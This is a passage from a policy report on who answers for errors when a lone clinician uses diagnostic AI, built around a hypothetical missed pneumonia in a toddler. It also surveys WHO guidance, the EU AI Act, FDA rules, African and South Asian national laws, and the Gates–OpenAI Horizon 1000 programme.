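Nobody has proved that any of these measures works for a doctor working alone with an AI. The five that take the least time add up to less than 20 hours a month. The doctor's share is about 25 minutes a night, or less if a nurse counts the patients' breaths and measures their oxygen levels.

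The silent trial has to come first, even if other safeguards cost less, because it could show that the hospital shouldn't use the tool at all. The named person and the paper fallback should also be in place on the first night. If money runs out, I would cut the calls to families of children with normal breathing and oxygen before cutting the measurements.

Under this plan, the nurse counts the feverish three-year-old's breaths before anyone opens the image reader, and gets 52 a minute. The doctor sees the skin drawing in below the girl's ribs and writes "probable pneumonia". The software gives a low score a minute later, but the diagnosis stays the same because staff act on the more worrying reading. If the nurse had miscounted and the girl had gone home, a call the next day might still have reached her mother. The monthly audit would have come too late to help her, but it might have shown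 that the software scores toddlers' films too low.

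## Who answers for a missed error, and what do the rules require?

The clinician who signs a diagnosis is usually the first to answer for an error in it, even if the hospital, the software company or the health ministry made that error likely. Current rules do little to change this in a hospital with one clinician on duty. None of the main international texts requires such a hospital to have a second reader for AI-assisted diagnoses, and the EU's rules on human oversight won't apply to most medical AI until August 2028.

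### When only the clinician is responsible

Suppose the feverish three-year-old goes home from the district hospital with untreated pneumonia and dies. The record shows that a clinical officer typed "chest X-ray normal" and prescribed paracetamol, but not that the laboratory was closed, other patients were waiting, and nobody had tested the image reader on toddlers. Safety researchers call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for faults that other people had more power to fix.

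Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and India have legal systems that draw on English common law. A family suing for negligence there generally has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, gave worse care than a reasonably competent clinician of the same kind would have, and so caused the harm.

The officer could argue that many competent clinicians would also have accepted the low score. The experiments offer some support. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who would have been right on their own gave up their answer roughly a third of the time. But a wrong score is a poor excuse for skipping a check as basic as counting a feverish child's breaths.

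The same experiments weaken the hospital's defence. If clinicians often follow wrong advice, a hospital that installs the software can foresee that some of its staff will do so, which makes it harder to treat the error as one employee's carelessness.

Proving the cause may be the family's biggest problem. Unless the hospital kept the film, the score and a record of the software version, nobody can tell whether the software missed the haze or the officer misread the screen. The family would also have to show that antibiotics would probably have saved the patient.

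Agreeing with the AI may offer some legal protection. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge a fictional doctor whose patient came to harm after an AI gave treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. The participants were members of the public, and a Kenyan judge might reason differently, but the result suggests that clinicians have some reason to fear disagreeing with the AI.

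In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) says it is unresolved how the clinician, the developer and the institution should share responsibility. He suggests making it easy to disagree with the AI and requiring clinicians to document that they have confirmed its recommendations. The documentation requirement could backfire for an officer working alone. It would create a signed statement that the officer had checked the output, but it would not give the officer more time to check it.

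### Five parties and one missed pneumonia

The table divides the duties in the girl's case among the people who could have prevented the error. The failures are hypothetical, and the division is a proposal, not a summary of any country's law.

| Party | Reasonable duty | Possible failure in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officer | Examine the child and act on danger signs | Did not count her breaths |
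| Hospital | Test the tool locally, train staff, keep records and provide someone to call | Left a tool for adults running on children's films |
| Vendor | State which patients the tool suits, and investigate reported errors | Let the software score a toddler's film without a warning |
| Ministry | Approve products, set minimum staffing and share reports of errors | Knew of similar misses elsewhere but did not warn the hospital |
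| Funder | Pay for testing and follow-up as well as software | Paid for licences and counted only the hospitals reached |

The officer could have caught this error in one minute, but the vendor could have prevented it in every hospital at once by blocking films from patients too young for the software. Under a fair rule, responsibility would depend on who knew about the weakness and who could most easily have fixed it. The hospital would bear more of the responsibility if it had ignored a clear warning from the vendor not to use the software on children, and the vendor would bear more if it had advertised the product for toddlers without adequate tests.

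European vendors will soon face stricter liability under a revised EU directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the company was negligent. The girl's family would probably have to rely on the law of their own country.

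### WHO guidance

The World Health Organization published general guidance on AI for health in 2021 and separate guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can process images or sound as well as text. Both are advice to governments and companies, not law.

In its 2021 guidance, WHO asks that people stay in control of medical decisions. Its 2024 guidance warns of automation bias, in which "errors are overlooked that would otherwise have been identified", and recommends "mandatory post-release auditing and impact assessments" by independent third parties when organizations deploy a model on a large scale.

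An outside audit would help the district hospital more than another reminder to be careful, because an officer working alone seldom learns about missed diagnoses. But a single audit of a national program could easily overlook a problem at one hospital. WHO has also discussed funds that compensate patients without requiring proof of fault. Such a fund could help the girl's family without a long dispute over who made the error, though somebody would still need to investigate it to prevent similar ones.

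### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, a category that includes most diagnostic software, so that people can oversee them "effectively". The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

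Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, here the hospital. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the adopted law, notes that the deployer must give the people overseeing the system competence, training, authority and support. An officer with no one to call arguably lacks support, but the Act doesn't specify how many colleagues would be enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize how the Act divides these responsibilities. It requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to enable awareness of automation bias. They argue that this focus neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it, and they expect the requirement to be hard to enforce. The Pakistani trial fits this criticism, since its 20-hour course did not prevent over-reliance. An inspector can check that the warning exists, but awareness alone may not change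 how a tired officer uses the system during a night shift.

The Act requires something like a second reader for certain biometric identification systems, but not for medical uses such as reading a child's chest X-ray. Under the text that DATUREX reproduces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

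The EU AI Act's deadlines have also changed. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. High-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review places medical devices in the second group. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's standalone list, so the 2027 date may apply to some hospital tools. A duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies.

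Even the 2028 date is uncertain for medical devices, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly. The Act wouldn't normally cover a hospital in Kenya using a product sold only in Africa. The Act could help such hospitals indirectly if a vendor sold the same well-tested version everywhere.

### The US guidance

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently decides which clinical software to regulate as a medical device. The FDA published one version on January 6 and replaced it on January 29.

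Under US law, decision support falls outside the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without directing the decision.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

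Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, so it remains a device. An LLM that comments on a typed note might meet all four. FDA gives the example of software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review. FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

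The fourth condition addresses automation bias. The guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), describes commission and omission errors and says that automation bias increases in urgent situations because there is "not sufficient time for the user to adequately consider other information". FDA therefore considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition and remains a device.

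This is a good rule for a hospital at night, but it's unclear when it applies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. For example, a toddler with a cough may not look urgent until someone counts her breaths.

The rule also assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons for a recommendation won't rely on it too much. The experiments on explanations and citations give little support for that assumption. FDA's recommendation that software point out missing or unexpected inputs may be more useful. For example, an LLM could alert the officer that the note contains no breathing rate. FDA also wants developers to describe the data behind the software, which would let clinicians judge whether it suits their patients, but an officer can't measure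 local accuracy from that description.

### Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Pakistan and India

The five countries' laws that affect clinical AI mostly concern personal data or the sale of medical devices. The table lists the main government texts up to the end of 2025. Several governments were still developing AI rules then, so hospitals should ask their ministry about any newer rules.

| Country | Law in force | Policy, guidance or draft |
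|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act 2019 | National AI strategy for 2025–2030 |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act 2023 | Draft national AI strategy, 2024 |
| Rwanda | Personal data and privacy law, 2021 | National AI policy, 2023 |
| Pakistan | Drug Regulatory Authority Act 2012 and Medical Devices Rules 2017 | Draft data protection bill, 2023; national AI policy, 2025 |
| India | Medical Devices Rules 2017, extended to all medical software in 2020 | Research council's AI ethics guidelines, 2023; draft guidance on medical device software, 2025 |

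The Kenyan and Nigerian laws give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Rwanda's law contains a similar right. This right could help a patient at a health post where software makes the diagnosis by itself. It would probably not help the girl, because a clinical officer formally made the decision, and the officer's signature can take it outside the rule even if the officer only accepted the score.

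Pakistan and India treat diagnostic software as a medical device, so the main legal duties fall on manufacturers and importers. India's rules require companies to report serious adverse events, but a company may never learn of a missed pneumonia if nobody connects it with the software. India's 2020 telemedicine guidelines bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing drugs. A registered doctor has to do both, which limits the AI-only care that some people propose for places without doctors.

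Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also have agencies that regulate medical devices. None appeared to have a binding rule specifically for diagnostic AI by the end of 2025.

### Backup staff, local tests and monitoring

| Rules | Second clinician | Test at each hospital | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | No | Advises local calibration for tuberculosis software | Recommends independent audits of large deployments |
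| EU AI Act | Not for medical AI | No, though the developer's data must suit the intended setting | Yes, by the provider and the hospital |
| FDA decision-support guidance | No | No | Not for software outside the device rules |
| Data laws in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda | No | No | They cover personal data, not diagnostic accuracy |
| Device rules in Pakistan and India | No | No | Mainly duties on manufacturers and importers |

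A hospital could comply with every rule in the table and still have only one officer on duty and no data on how well the software reads its patients' films. Device regulators can approve or withdraw a product, but they usually have no power over a hospital's night roster. The health ministry, or whoever pays the staff, would have to set a rule on backup staffing.

### The 1,000-clinic programme

Funders could set conditions where the law doesn't. Horizon 1000, a programme of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, may be the largest test of this. In January, OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. The programme starts in Rwanda, and HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reported plans to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

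In its announcement, OpenAI promises to judge success by what "meaningfully improves care for patients" and health workers. It sets no public conditions on minimum staffing, local validation, error monitoring or a fallback when the software fails. The grant agreements may contain such conditions, but patients and outside researchers haven't seen them and so can't hold anyone to them.

allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (July 2026) still described the programme as starting with a pilot in Rwanda and the 1,000 clinics as a plan for 2028. There appears to be no public count of the clinics reached by late 2026. The target covers primary care, so district hospitals might not benefit from any safeguards the programme develops.

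The budget seems large enough to pay for some checks. It averages $50,000 per clinic, though part of that is technology and support, not cash. At the Kenyan trial's cost of about four US cents per patient, a clinic with 20,000 visits a year would spend $800 annually on the model. Validation, follow-up calls and specialist audits could cost much more and still fit within the average. But in many places, $50,000 over about three years would not pay for a second clinician every night. Clinics would also need another source of money after the programme ended.

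OpenAI both funds the programme and supplies the technology, so it has an interest in clinics continuing to use its models as well as in patients doing well. An independent evaluator with the right to publish bad results would make the programme's findings more credible.

The Gates Foundation is also paying for research. In February 2026, it launched a three-year, $60 million fund with the Wellcome Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to the Borgen Project's *AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study*. The fund will support researchers who evaluate LLMs in clinical settings, software that reads scans, and models that predict disease, with priority for tools designed for places with few resources. This is encouraging, but it doesn't oblige clinics to test other tools before using them.

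In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on expanding access to AI, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). That sum covers education and agriculture as well as health. In *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, Bishop (2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said efficiencies from AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. If those cuts remove nurses or laboratory staff, a hospital that adopts AI could lose the people who would have caught its mistakes.

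### Do strict rules protect patients or deny them care?

allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports his warning that health inequalities will deepen if Africa gets AI only after richer countries have benefited from it. Some legal scholars go further and argue that requiring a medical expert to oversee each use of AI is impractical in hospitals that use AI because they have no such expert. They want the state to certify and regulate the tools instead, so that patients can still use them.

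Certification would take some of the burden off the lone officer, and a national agency can test software far better than one hospital can. But certification happens before anyone knows how the tool performs in a particular hospital, and the agencies may also be short of experts.

Vyonne Njeri, the Kenyan clinical officer whose AI alert led to the discovery of a baby's heart defect, told a Gates Foundation meeting in Dakar in October 2026 that AI must never take over clinical judgement. THISDAY's *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa’s Development Challenges* (2026) reports that she also stressed the continued need for trained staff and accessible clinics. Wanting both AI and trained staff is reasonable, but it leaves open what a regulator should do where the staff are missing.

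The answer depends a lot on how long a rule delays a useful tool. In the earlier invented example, AI reduced errors from 30 to 20 per 100 children with a cough. A hospital that sees 300 such children a month would make 360 fewer errors a year, so a rule that delayed the tool for a year would do serious harm. But in another version of the example, a less accurate AI and a clinician who followed its mistakes too readily raised errors to 34 per 100, which would add 144 errors a year at the same hospital.

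A one-month trial before launch is much easier to defend. It would allow 30 avoidable errors if the tool were useful, but prevent 144 in the first year if it were harmful. Under these assumptions, the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is harmful is more than about one in six. This assumes that the trial can tell a useful tool from a harmful one. A silent trial can do that only in part, so monitoring after launch would still be needed to catch the harm it missed.

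Rules could also depend on what the software is allowed to change. A hospital could quickly start using an LLM that only reminds the officer to count a child's breaths. An image reader whose low score can send a child home without treatment needs local testing first, and someone other than the night officer should be responsible for showing that it works.
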